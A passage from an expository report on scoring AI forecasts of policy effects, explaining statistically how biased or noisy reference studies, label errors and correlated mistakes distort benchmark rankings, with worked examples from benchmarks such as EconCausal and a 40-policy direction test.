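None of the methods raised a false alarm on the sound version. ARGUS missed three flaws, all involving deleted evidence, and abstained each time. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a larger set of planted flaws, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found every flaw where the text described a bad choice. But it also rated the sound version as medium or high risk in 18 of 22 comparisons, so its perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell good studies from bad ones.

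ARGUS did much worse on real papers. Across 26 economics papers, it abstained on about 40% of the judgements. For five of the papers, two people independently made the same 55 judgements and then settled their differences. ARGUS abstained on 22 of these, although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22. On the other 33, it gave a harsher rating than they did 25 times and never a more lenient one. Often it had retrieved a loosely related passage, did not find the evidence there and reported a high risk.

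A rule that softened such ratings raised agreement from 8 to 25 of the 33 judgements, one fewer than if every rating had been "medium". Zhang and colleagues designed ARGUS for climate-policy papers but have not yet tested it on real ones.

ARGUS gave a rating of high risk 24 times in the five papers, while the human reviewers gave it twice. An examiner who rejected every study that ARGUS rated high risk would therefore lose many usable reference answers. It would be safer to have ARGUS find the passages about each assumption for a person to read. That person would still need to work out how large a divergence in earlier trends the study could have missed, because ARGUS does not check this.

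## How errors in the reference answer change a forecaster's score

A study can pass every step of that procedure and still miss the true effect by several hundredths of a standard deviation. When an examiner scores a forecast against the study's estimate, the score reflects the study's error as well as the forecaster's.

### Squared error against an imperfect answer

Let f be the forecast and t the true effect. The reference answer is t + b + e, where b is the study's bias and e is its sampling error, which averages zero and has variance s² (so s is the standard error). The forecast then differs from the reference answer by (f − t − b) − e. Squaring this and averaging over all the samples the study might have drawn gives

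average squared error = (f − t − b)² + s²

because the cross term, −2(f − t − b)e, averages zero. Sampling error adds s² to everybody's score. Bias moves the target, so the best score goes to whoever predicts t + b.

Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD, the bias is 0.05 SD and the standard error is 0.06 SD:

| Forecast | True squared error | Average measured squared error | After subtracting s² |
|---|---|---|---|
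| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0061 | 0.0025 |
| 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0 |

When the reference estimate is biased, the less accurate forecaster can score better, and subtracting the estimate's squared standard error, s², from both forecasters' squared errors does not change the gap between them. Vivalt makes this subtraction when scoring AI forecasts. Without it, a forecaster tested on small studies looks worse than an equally good one tested on large studies. The subtraction can't remove bias, because the standard error does not measure it.

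Subtracting s² corrects the score only on average. A forecast equal to the estimate gets a corrected score of −0.0036, although its true squared error cannot be negative. The correction also fails if journals publish results selectively. In the earlier example, policies with a true effect of 0.10 SD and a standard error of 0.05 SD had significant estimates that averaged 0.14 SD. Those estimates vary less than their standard errors imply, so subtracting s² removes too much. A forecaster who always said 0.14 would average about −0.0016, and one who correctly said 0.10 would average about −0.0001. An average well below zero therefore suggests selective publication or standard errors that are too large.

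Even an unbiased study often favours the worse forecast. If the standard error is 0.06 SD, a forecast of 0.15 SD beats a correct forecast of 0.10 SD whenever the estimate exceeds 0.125 SD, which happens 34% of the time. Averaging scores over many studies solves this, and it takes fewer studies when they are precise. Suppose one forecaster is always right and another is always 0.05 SD too high. An 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them requires about 11 independent studies with standard errors of 0.03 SD, 45 with 0.06 SD, or 181 with 0.12 SD.

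*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proves that more precise reference answers make it easier to tell forecasters apart. It illustrates this with forecasts of US economic growth, which official statistics also measure with error. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence that they did was stronger when the measure of growth was more precise.

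Many researchers report absolute errors instead, because a few large misses can dominate an average of squared errors. But with absolute errors, noise in the reference answers can reverse a ranking of forecasters even if those answers are unbiased. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, showed this for forecasts of how much share prices will fluctuate. The same can happen with forecasts of policy effects. Suppose 60% of policies have no effect, 40% have an effect of 0.20 SD, and every study is unbiased with a standard error of 0.20 SD.

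| Forecast for every policy | True absolute error | Measured absolute error | True squared error | Measured squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.189 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 0.06 | 0.092 | 0.179 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The forecaster who always says 0 has the smaller absolute error against the true effect but the larger one against the reference answer. Errors in the reference answer add 0.04 to both forecasters' squared errors, so their order and the gap between them stay the same. An examiner should therefore rank forecasters by squared error and use absolute error only to describe the typical size of a miss.

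### Bias that the forecaster shares

Over many questions, the measured squared error differs from the true one by

average of b² + average of s² − 2 × average of (b × forecaster's error)

The first two terms are the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions. Rankings are therefore unaffected, on average, if the studies' biases are unrelated to the forecasters' errors. Hoga and Dimitriadis state this condition as a requirement that nobody could have predicted the error in the reference answer from what the forecasters knew. Nagata and Oya (2012) pointed out in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* that a standard measure of share price volatility probably violates the related condition that Patton needed, because the measure is biased.

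Forecasts by language models are likely to break the condition too. A model learns what policies do largely from published research, so if studies of some policy tend to share a flaw, the model may have absorbed their bias. Testing the model only on studies published after its training ended ensures that it hasn't memorised the results, but the new studies may use the same design as the old ones and have the same flaw.

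Suppose the studies' biases average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD. One forecaster's errors are unrelated to these biases and have a standard deviation of 0.08 SD. A second forecaster reproduces each study's full bias and adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 SD.

| Forecaster | True squared error | Measured squared error, minus s² |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0064 | 0.0164 |
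| Shares the bias | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |

The forecaster who shares the reference answer's bias has almost twice the other forecaster's true error, but less than a sixth of the measured error. A forecaster who shares only a fifth of the bias also scores better than an otherwise equally good forecaster who shares none of it, despite being less accurate.

Researchers don't yet know how much bias language models absorb in this way. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes comparing the share of positive results in the published literature of several medical fields with the success rate in trial registries, then checking whether models make larger errors in the fields where the two differ most. For policies, researchers could score the same models against randomised trials and against non-randomised studies. A model that beats the others only when the answers come from non-randomised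 studies may be reproducing those studies' biases, though the comparison is fair only if the two sets of policies are similar.

### Adding the spread of bias to the score

An examiner rarely knows the bias of a particular study but may know how much bias varies among similar ones. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, turned this into a wider standard error:

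effective standard error = √(s² + τ² + m²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of bias across studies, and m is the standard error of the estimated average bias. They first subtract that average bias from the estimate. They used 44 trials of development programmes in which some people did not take up the programme they were offered, or took it up without the encouragement the trial provided. This let them compare people who took up a programme with people who did not, as a researcher without a trial would, and then compare the result with the trial's estimate for the same people.

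With the best of the three methods, the average bias was −0.047 SD (m = 0.035) and τ was 0.161 SD, so even an infinitely large study would have an effective standard error of 0.165 SD. The usual 95% intervals contained the trial's estimate 70% of the time, and the wider ones did so 94% of the time. These figures come from methods that adjust for people's measured characteristics at one point in time, so an examiner should not apply 0.161 to the three designs covered here. The approach does apply to those designs, and Chetty and colleagues adopted it for their digital twins.

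To use it on an average score, let λ be the fraction of each study's bias that the forecaster has absorbed. If biases average zero,

true squared error = measured squared error − s² − (1 − 2λ)τ²

In one example, the measured squared error is 0.030, the standard error is 0.06 SD and τ is 0.10 SD, the spread found for the best group of studies in the pooled comparisons with trials.

| Share of bias absorbed (λ) | True squared error | Square root (SD) |
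|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0164 | 0.13 |
| ½ | 0.0264 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.0364 | 0.19 |

If the forecaster is independent, the examiner should subtract τ² from the score, because the forecaster is more accurate than the score suggests. If the forecaster shares the bias completely, the examiner should add τ². An examiner who doesn't know how much of the bias the forecaster shares (λ) should report the whole range between these two results, since subtracting τ² automatically would reward models that copy the literature's mistakes.

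The effective standard error also limits how well a single study can distinguish between two close forecasts. An estimate of 0.15 SD with a standard error of 0.06 SD is 1.41 times as likely if the true effect is 0.15 SD as if it is 0.10 SD. With a τ of 0.10 SD, that ratio falls to 1.10, which is hardly a reason to prefer either forecast.

### Wrong signs in tests of direction

Now suppose forecasters only have to say whether a policy raises or lowers an outcome. A forecaster is right with probability p, and the answer key is right with probability q. With two possible answers, the forecaster gets the point if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

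measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| True accuracy | Key always right | Key right 85% of the time | Key right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The better forecaster stays ahead, but every gap shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1. With a key that is right 85% of the time, a lead of 10 points becomes 7. An examiner who knows q can reverse the calculation:

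true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

Dividing by 2q − 1 also magnifies chance variation, so the examiner still loses information. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many imperfect labels are equivalent to one perfect label when the errors are independent and the rate of wrong labels is known. By the formula above, measuring a forecaster whose true accuracy is 90% equally precisely takes about 3.9 times as many questions when q is 0.85 as with a perfect key.

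The size of the effect largely determines q. If the study's standard error is 0.06 SD, the chance that its estimate has the right sign is:

| True effect | Sampling error only | With a spread of bias of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 80% | 67% |
| 0.10 SD | 95% | 80% |
| 0.20 SD | more than 99% | 96% |

Reference answers are therefore least reliable for small effects, which are also likely to be the hardest to forecast. Dropping questions about small effects would make the remaining reference answers more reliable, but it would also make the test easier, and the score would measure accuracy only on large effects.

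All of this assumes that the forecaster's errors are independent of the errors in the key. Lam and Stork also derived limits on the true error rate without that assumption, but they can be very wide when there are only two possible answers. If measured accuracy is 78% and the key is right 85% of the time, true accuracy could range from 63%, if the forecaster repeats every mistake in the key, to 93%, if it repeats none of them.

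Shared mistakes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is right on 85% of questions, and one forecaster is right 90% of the time whether or not the key is. A rival is also right 90% of the time where the key is right, but repeats the key's answer on 80% of the questions where it is wrong. The rival's true accuracy is 79.5%, yet it would score 88.5% on the test, while the better forecaster would score 78%. A forecaster whose errors were independent of the key's could not be expected to score above 85%, so a model that reliably does so must share some of the key's mistakes.

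Tests of software have the same problem. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, noted that labels from users or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make. Researchers can correct image labels by looking at the photographs again. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, with corrected labels for the image collection ImageNet, a small model would beat a larger one of the same type if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

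*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) is more reassuring about rankings. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, model rankings before and after label correction had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.90, so about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. Individual marks changed far more than totals. In one comparison, a model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost it for 13% of its original successes. Roughly one mark in six changed, but the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

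Policy researchers can't observe what would have happened without a law, so they need indirect ways to find wrong reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged suspicious labels using a statistical model of how different AI models answer each question. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Some models also agreed with the wrong labels unusually often. An examiner testing policy forecasts could use this method to choose which studies to re-examine, but it would probably miss the most damaging errors. If all the models had learned the same mistaken result, they would agree with the reference answer and the method wouldn't flag it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models do so more. Agreement among five models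 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasters would be.

### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

Some tests add a third answer, "no effect", and use it whenever a study found nothing statistically significant. This mixes up policies that do nothing with studies that were too small. Consider a policy that truly raises an outcome by 0.10 SD:

| Standard error of the study | Chance that the key says "no effect" |
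|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 8% |
| 0.06 SD | 61% |
| 0.10 SD | 83% |

A forecaster who correctly answers "increase" would lose the point in most studies with a standard error of 0.06 SD. A forecaster who could guess the study's size would have an advantage over one who knew only what the policy does.

In the earlier example of 200 policies, 143 studies found no significant effect, but 48 of those were about policies that worked. A forecaster who knew every true effect would therefore score only 66% on the questions labelled "no effect". The models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 19% on such questions. Errors in the reference answers probably don't explain all of that shortfall, but they mean the 19% doesn't measure only the models' ability to recognise policies that do nothing. Lee and colleagues are careful to describe the task as predicting what a study reported.

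A better rule is for the examiner to choose the smallest effect that matters, say 0.05 SD, and label an effect "negligible" only if the whole 95% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05 SD. This requires a standard error below about 0.026 SD. An estimate of 0.02 SD qualifies if its standard error is 0.01 SD, but not if it is 0.06 SD, in which case the examiner should leave the question out. The rule leaves fewer questions and requires a judgement about what matters, but anyone can see and dispute the threshold.

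*No Note Is an Island* only partly deals with errors in the reference answer, because it labels outcomes by the size of the change rather than by significance. A change of 19% counts as "stable" and one of 21% as an "increase", however uncertain the estimate of activity without the policy. A perfect forecaster could easily lose the point when the true change is close to 20%. Excluding changes whose intervals include the cutoff would fix this, though a test with only 40 questions might not have many left.

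### Estimates for a different group of people

An unbiased, precise study still produces a wrong score if it estimates a different effect from the one forecast. Suppose a programme raises test scores by 0.20 SD among the 30% of pupils who are compliers and by 0.05 SD among everybody else. The average effect is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095 SD. An instrumental variables study estimates the effect on compliers, 0.20 SD. Scored against that estimate, a correct forecast for all pupils appears to be wrong by 0.105 SD, while a forecast of 0.20 SD for all pupils, which really is wrong by that amount, gets a perfect score.

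This mismatch acts like bias in the error formula. It is as large as the spread of bias among the best studies in the comparisons with trials, and collecting more data on the compliers would not reduce it. Defiers can make it worse, as in the earlier example where they turned a positive effect into a negative estimate. But *Tolerating defiance?* (de Chaisemartin, 2014) shows that instruments still recover a causal effect under a much weaker condition than monotonicity.

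Unlike most biases, a mismatch between the group in the question and the group in the study can often be fixed. The simplest remedy is to ask about the group that the study measured. If the forecasts already exist, the examiner can calculate a range for the average effect across all pupils. When compliers are 30% of pupils and their effect is 0.20 SD, the average effect is 0.06 SD if the programme does nothing for the others and 0.20 SD if it helps them equally. A forecast of 0.095 SD lies inside that range and should not lose marks. The range is valid only if the programme's average effect on the other pupils is not harmful and is no larger than its effect on compliers.

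With data on individuals, an examiner can also score forecasts for particular kinds of people. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) describes how to do this using a transformed outcome. In a trial that treats half the participants, a standard version multiplies each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's outcome by −2. If trained people earn $14,000 on average and untrained people $12,000, the transformed outcomes average half of $28,000 minus half of $24,000, or $2,000, which is the effect of training.

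Each transformed value is an extremely noisy but unbiased estimate of the effect for someone like that person, so squared errors still rank forecasts correctly given enough people. An examiner could compare forecasts for women over 50 or for people without a diploma, even if the original study reported only one average. Without a trial, the method works only if the researchers measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome, so it does not solve the problem of bias.

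### Scoring ranges

Which forecaster scores better can depend on whether a forecast range is meant to contain the true effect or the study's estimate. Suppose the true effects of some kind of policy have a mean of 0.10 SD and a standard deviation of 0.08 SD, and one forecaster gives exactly that distribution for every policy. Another gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.128 SD. The studies are unbiased and have standard errors of 0.10 SD.

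| | Well-calibrated forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% ranges that contain the true effect | 80% | 96% |
| 80% ranges that contain the estimate | 58% | 80% |
| Log score against the estimates (lower is better) | −1.24 | −1.56 |
| Log score, corrected | −2.03 | −1.86 |

Judged against the estimates, the well-calibrated forecaster looks badly overconfident and the rival looks perfect. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, described the general problem: the usual scores reward good forecasts of the observations and not of the truth. The log score in the table penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happened. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference answer r, the corrected version is

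log σ + ((r − μ)² − s²) / (2σ²)

apart from a constant. It subtracts the sampling variance, as in the correction for squared error, and puts the better forecaster back in front. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, proposed an alternative that has the same average but varies less from question to question. It first moves each noisy estimate towards the average effect. Here, an estimate of 0.30 SD would count as about 0.18 SD, with an allowance for the remaining uncertainty. The examiner must then know how true effects are distributed, which is seldom the case for policies.

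*Properization* (2018) suggests the simpler method of adding the noise to the forecast before scoring it. The examiner widens the good forecaster's standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.128 SD, which matches the spread of the estimates, and the rival's from 0.128 to 0.162 SD, which is too wide. An examiner can also account for bias by using the effective standard error to widen the forecast. If bias had a spread of 0.10 SD and were unrelated to the forecasts, the good forecaster's original 80% ranges would contain only 47% of the estimates.

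Asking forecasters for a range for the reported estimate, as Vivalt does, removes the need to correct for sampling error. But a government deciding whether to adopt a policy needs to know its true effect. If a model has learned how much published estimates are exaggerated, its ranges may contain 80% of those estimates and still be centred further from zero than the true effects.

### How much each study should count

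More precise studies provide more information about a forecaster, but weighting each study by 1/s² gives very large studies too much influence. The main phone-pouch study had a standard error of about 0.004 SD, so it would count 225 times as much as a study with a standard error of 0.06 SD, and a bias in the pouch study could decide the whole test. Weighting by 1/(s² + τ²) is safer. With a τ of 0.10 SD, the pouch study counts only 1.4 times as much as the other study. Because the bias term τ² makes up most of the sum for any reasonably precise study, giving all such studies equal weight is nearly as good and easier to explain.

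Many questions can come from the same study. They share its data, its comparison group and probably much of its bias, which does not average out however many outcomes the study reports. Vivalt therefore averages errors within each paper, then weights every paper equally. When papers counted equally, GPT-5.5's average squared error on 1,459 questions from 36 papers was 38% of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 50% when questions counted equally.

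The number of questions also exaggerates how certain the result is. If each study contributes k answers and the correlation between answers within a study is ρ, then

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

He collected 8,000 answers, 200 for each of 40 policies. The estimated correlation between answers about the same policy was 0.671, so the 8,000 answers carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. For an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 8,000 independent answers. The 59 is approximate because the correlation comes from a model that works on a transformed scale. But repeating the same 40 questions, however many times, could never provide more information about other policies than asking each question once would if the answers had no randomness.

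The 40 questions in *No Note Is an Island* cover only five rule changes, so they are less independent than they appear. With eight questions per change and a correlation of 0.5 within each change, they would be worth about nine independent questions. Having 12 people answer them makes the human average more stable but adds no rule changes.

Examiners can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole studies. Lee and colleagues repeatedly draw papers at random, keep all the test questions from each paper drawn, and see how much the accuracy varies. This method assumes that the papers are independent. Ten minimum-wage papers that use the same employment records and the same neighbouring states may share a bias, in which case an examiner should resample them as one group.

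## AI predictions of the direction of published effects

In most tests of this kind, AI models predict the direction of effects that researchers have already published. Evaluators can write thousands of these questions and grade the answers automatically. The score measures how often a model's predictions match published findings, which may differ from how often they are right about the policy.

### Forty well-known policies

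Yanjie He included a policy in the 40-case test if a peer-reviewed study had estimated its effect with a randomised trial or one of the three designs, the finding was unambiguous, and the study was so prominent that it was probably in the models' training data. Twenty-six of the questions are the three-way ones described earlier (increase, decrease or no significant change), and the other 14 ask for a yes or no, such as whether a minimum-wage rise reduced employment. Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which produced the 8,000 answers.

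| Prompt | All questions | Three-way questions |
|---|---|---|
| List causal channels and confounders, then answer | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| Some analysts think the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

Accuracy was 79.6% overall, 98.7% on the yes-or-no questions and 69.3% on the three-way ones. GPT-5.2 did best with 96.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79.8%), Claude Opus 4.6 (74.7%) and GPT-4.1 (67.6%).

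The answer key makes these figures hard to interpret. The right answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions is "no", so a model that always says "no" would get them all right. "No significant change" is never the right answer to the 26 three-way questions, so a model that chooses it out of caution is always wrong. Answering "no" to every yes-or-no question and "decrease" to every three-way question would get 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's score.

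The three-way questions also ask what would have happened if the government had not adopted the policy, so if a policy raised an outcome, the right answer is "decrease". A model that knows the published finding but overlooks the "not" will give the opposite answer. In one case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. The models answered this question correctly only 39% of the time. He concludes that they could not overcome the intuition that fines deter people, but a model that remembered the result and overlooked the "not" would also have answered "increase" and been wrong.

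Misreading would also explain why the models did no better on findings that He classed as obvious (68.2%) than on counter-intuitive ones (69.0%). Asking the same questions without the "not" would show how much of the error comes from the wording.

The main conclusion of He's paper is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when a finding is counter-intuitive. Compared with the plain question, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious three-way cases and 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. But there are only eight counter-intuitive cases of this type, so the 12.9-point gap between the two gains is equivalent to about one of those eight questions.

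The classification is questionable. He made it alone, then had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predict all 40 results. They got 63% to 65% right, and their agreement with one another was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people expect different results, it is hard to say which findings contradict expectations.

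### Ten thousand effects from economics journals

*EconCausal* covers far more ground. Lee and colleagues started with 5,006 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. They used language models to turn the papers into questions:

1. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed the causal effects its authors claimed. The researchers kept an effect if it appeared in at least two of the lists, and settled its direction by majority vote.
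2. A model summarised the paper's setting in up to 100 words and recorded the research design.
3. A model checked whether that summary and design fitted each individual effect, and edited them where they did not.
4. Three other models scored every entry from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the direction matched the authors' preferred estimate. The researchers dropped entries that averaged below 2 on any criterion or below 15 in total, which removed 27.3%.

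This left 10,490 effects from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors, including two of the benchmark's authors, also rated 206 entries. They approved 86.6% of the rated entries that had passed the filter, and gave 97.6% of all 206 at least 2 out of 3 for direction.

The labels therefore usually match what the papers report, but extraction is not always this reliable. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) also had language models vote on the direction of effects in economics papers for *CAUSALVERIFY*, and a blinded human check of 30 papers agreed only weakly with the labels (0.29 on the same scale as before). That sample included extra papers on which the models had disagreed, so agreement is probably higher for a typical paper.

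Extracting a paper's findings faithfully does not correct errors in the paper itself. Lee and colleagues illustrate their task with New Jersey's minimum-wage rise from $4.25 to $5.05, for which different data gave "increase", "decrease" and "none".

In the basic test, a model sees the summary of the setting, the policy or other cause, and the outcome, then picks one of four labels. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.9% of the economics questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.1% of the finance questions. The average over 19 models was 69% in economics and 67% in finance, but it varied enormously with the published result:

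| Published result | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 80% | 81% |
| Decrease | 66% | 65% |
| No significant effect | 18% | 10% |
| Mixed | 14% | 25% |

The 19% average for non-significant effects covers all the benchmark's tests and partly reflects small studies that missed real effects. The models also seem to rarely withhold a direction. When the researchers removed the setting and offered GPT-4o an "unknown" option, it chose it for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions.

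### When a related study found something else

A second test also gives the model the result of a related study. For example, the model is told that a higher subsidy raised insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then has to predict the effect of a subsidy in a different insurance market. The researchers made 415 such pairs of studies. The two studies had the same label in 291 pairs and different labels in 124.

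| What the model saw | Accuracy when the labels agree | Accuracy when the labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| The question and an unrelated result | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The question and the related result | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related result helped when the labels agreed and lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when they differed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models apply findings to places where they don't hold. The comparison with unrelated results supports this, because extra text alone lowered accuracy much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, was less affected and still got 80.6% of the conflicting cases right.

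How much this counts as a failure depends on why the two studies disagree. In 50 of the 124 conflicting pairs, one study reported an increase and the other a decrease. The other 74 involve "none" or "mixed", and a smaller sample can turn an "increase" into a "none" even when the two places don't differ. Even in a reversal, one of the studies may be biased, and a model that followed the better study would then be marked wrong. The related result lowered accuracy most in the 50 reversals, by 17.3 points. This makes copying a more convincing explanation than sample size, but it doesn't show which study was right.

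Neither benchmark reports accuracy by research design. He gives no such breakdown for the 40 cases, and Lee and colleagues recorded the design behind every effect but report accuracy only by label, field and year. So nobody has yet shown whether the models agree more often with randomised trials than with, say, instrumental variables studies. The existing data could be used to test this, though a fair comparison would have to allow for the different topics that each design tends to cover.

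### Tests of designing and running a study

Some benchmarks with similar names instead test whether a model can do the researcher's job. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave GPT-5.3 real datasets and 174 causal questions, many from studies that Lal, Stommes, Chiu and their colleagues reanalysed. The model had to specify a design and then estimate the effect.

| Design | Right design | Every detail right | Median error in the estimate |
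|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| All questions, including other designs | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

The 11.4% score for regression discontinuity looks worse than it is, because in 28 of the 44 questions the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect" while the key required "conditional average treatment effect". The model's errors with instruments are more serious. In one study, the researchers used the sex of a man's next-younger sibling as an instrument for the share of sisters among his siblings, but the model used no instrument.

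For *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models no data and asked them to propose a design for each of 744 published policy studies. On the 74 studies published in 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 0.493 for its choice of method. These results are relevant to whether a model could help an examiner produce reference answers, but they don't show whether it can forecast a policy's effects, since a model might analyse data well and predict badly, or the reverse.

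### A disputed answer: right-to-carry gun laws

Economists have argued for almost three decades about whether American states' right-to-carry laws, which let people carry concealed handguns, raise or lower violent crime.

Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, used US county data from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws deter violent crime. They calculated that the country would have had about 1,500 fewer murders a year if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992. Black and Nagin (1998), in *Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?*, reanalysed the data and argued that the results were sensitive to whether Florida was included. Lott (1998) replied that this was true of fewer than 1% of the regressions he had reported.

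In 2004 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the evidence on right-to-carry laws. According to *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017), the panel found that violent crime, relative to national patterns, was higher in the adopting states after the laws passed. But the estimates depended so heavily on the choice of statistical model that the panel could not identify the laws' effect.

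Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) used 14 more years of data and 11 more adoptions, and found that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime. They report that their preferred regression, unlike Lott and Mustard's model, satisfies the parallel trends assumption and shows a significant increase. They also used synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier crime rates. They estimated with this method that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after adoption. The dispute continued in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* (2019), where the same three researchers accused two critics, Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell, of serious coding errors.

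He takes the 2019 study as the reference answer. Because of the reversed wording, the right answer is "decrease", meaning that violent crime would have been lower without the laws. An examiner writing the question earlier would have made a different key:

| Year | Evidence | Violent crime without the laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Lott and Mustard | increase |
| 2004 | National Research Council | leave the question out |
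| 2019 | Donohue and colleagues | decrease |

The models gave the 2019 answer in 38% of attempts (about 76 of 200), their worst result on any of the 40 policies. He does not report how the other attempts split. A model that answered "increase" may have matched Lott and Mustard's finding, which might not be a mistake, or it may have recalled the 2019 finding but missed the "not". A model that answered "no significant change" may have been expressing the uncertainty the 2004 panel described, since the test has no "unknown" option. It may also have followed the prompt that mentioned sceptical analysts. None of these explanations would show that the model can't reason about policy.

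The 2019 study is the better evidence, because it covers many more adoptions and two methods give estimates with the same sign. But the methods are not fully independent. Both use states without the laws to estimate what would have happened in the adopting states, so anything else that raised crime in the adopting states would bias both estimates. An examiner could reasonably keep the question, but should report the score with and without it. Dropping it would raise accuracy on the three-way questions only from 69.3% to about 70.6%, but on the eight counter-intuitive ones from 69% to about 73%. Its place among the counter-intuitive questions is also debatable, since many people would expect more handguns to lead to more violence.

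### A lean in the models or in the labels

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *EconCausal*, tested whether models favour one side of such arguments. For each of the 10,490 effects, four language models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect, without seeing the published result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 effects, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. The published result matched one of the two expectations for 878 of these: the pro-intervention one for 507 (57.7%) and the pro-market one for 371 (42.3%).

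Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention. Average accuracy was 70.3% on those questions and 59.8% on the others. The three exceptions were among the newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 percentage points more accurate on pro-market results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were each less than one point more accurate.

The gap does not by itself show that the models have a political lean. Imagine a forecaster with no politics who knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest. From reading the literature, this forecaster has learned that the pro-intervention side turns out to be right 57.7% of the time, and guesses in that proportion:

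| | Pro-intervention results | Pro-market results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| Invented forecaster | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The real models don't necessarily work like this, but the skew in the labels toward the pro-intervention side is enough to produce a gap of the observed size. The models' answers were only slightly more skewed than the labels. When the models picked one of the two sides, they picked the pro-intervention side 59.5% of the time.

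The direction of the mistakes is a better test. The invented forecaster would make about 150 errors in each direction. On average, the proprietary models made 2.3 more pro-intervention than pro-market errors per 100 errors, and the open-weight models made 7.3 more. This suggests a small lean beyond the one in the labels, mainly in the open-weight models. Individual models differ from one another far more than these two averages do, ranging from 16.9 more pro-intervention errors per 100 for Qwen3-8B to 10.2 more pro-market errors per 100 for Claude Opus 4.6.

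Lee and colleagues also compared equal numbers of questions from each side, matched by topic and estimated difficulty, and still found a gap of 9.5 points. Balancing the questions cannot remove an expectation the models had already learned from an unbalanced literature, so the invented forecaster would also show a gap on the balanced set.

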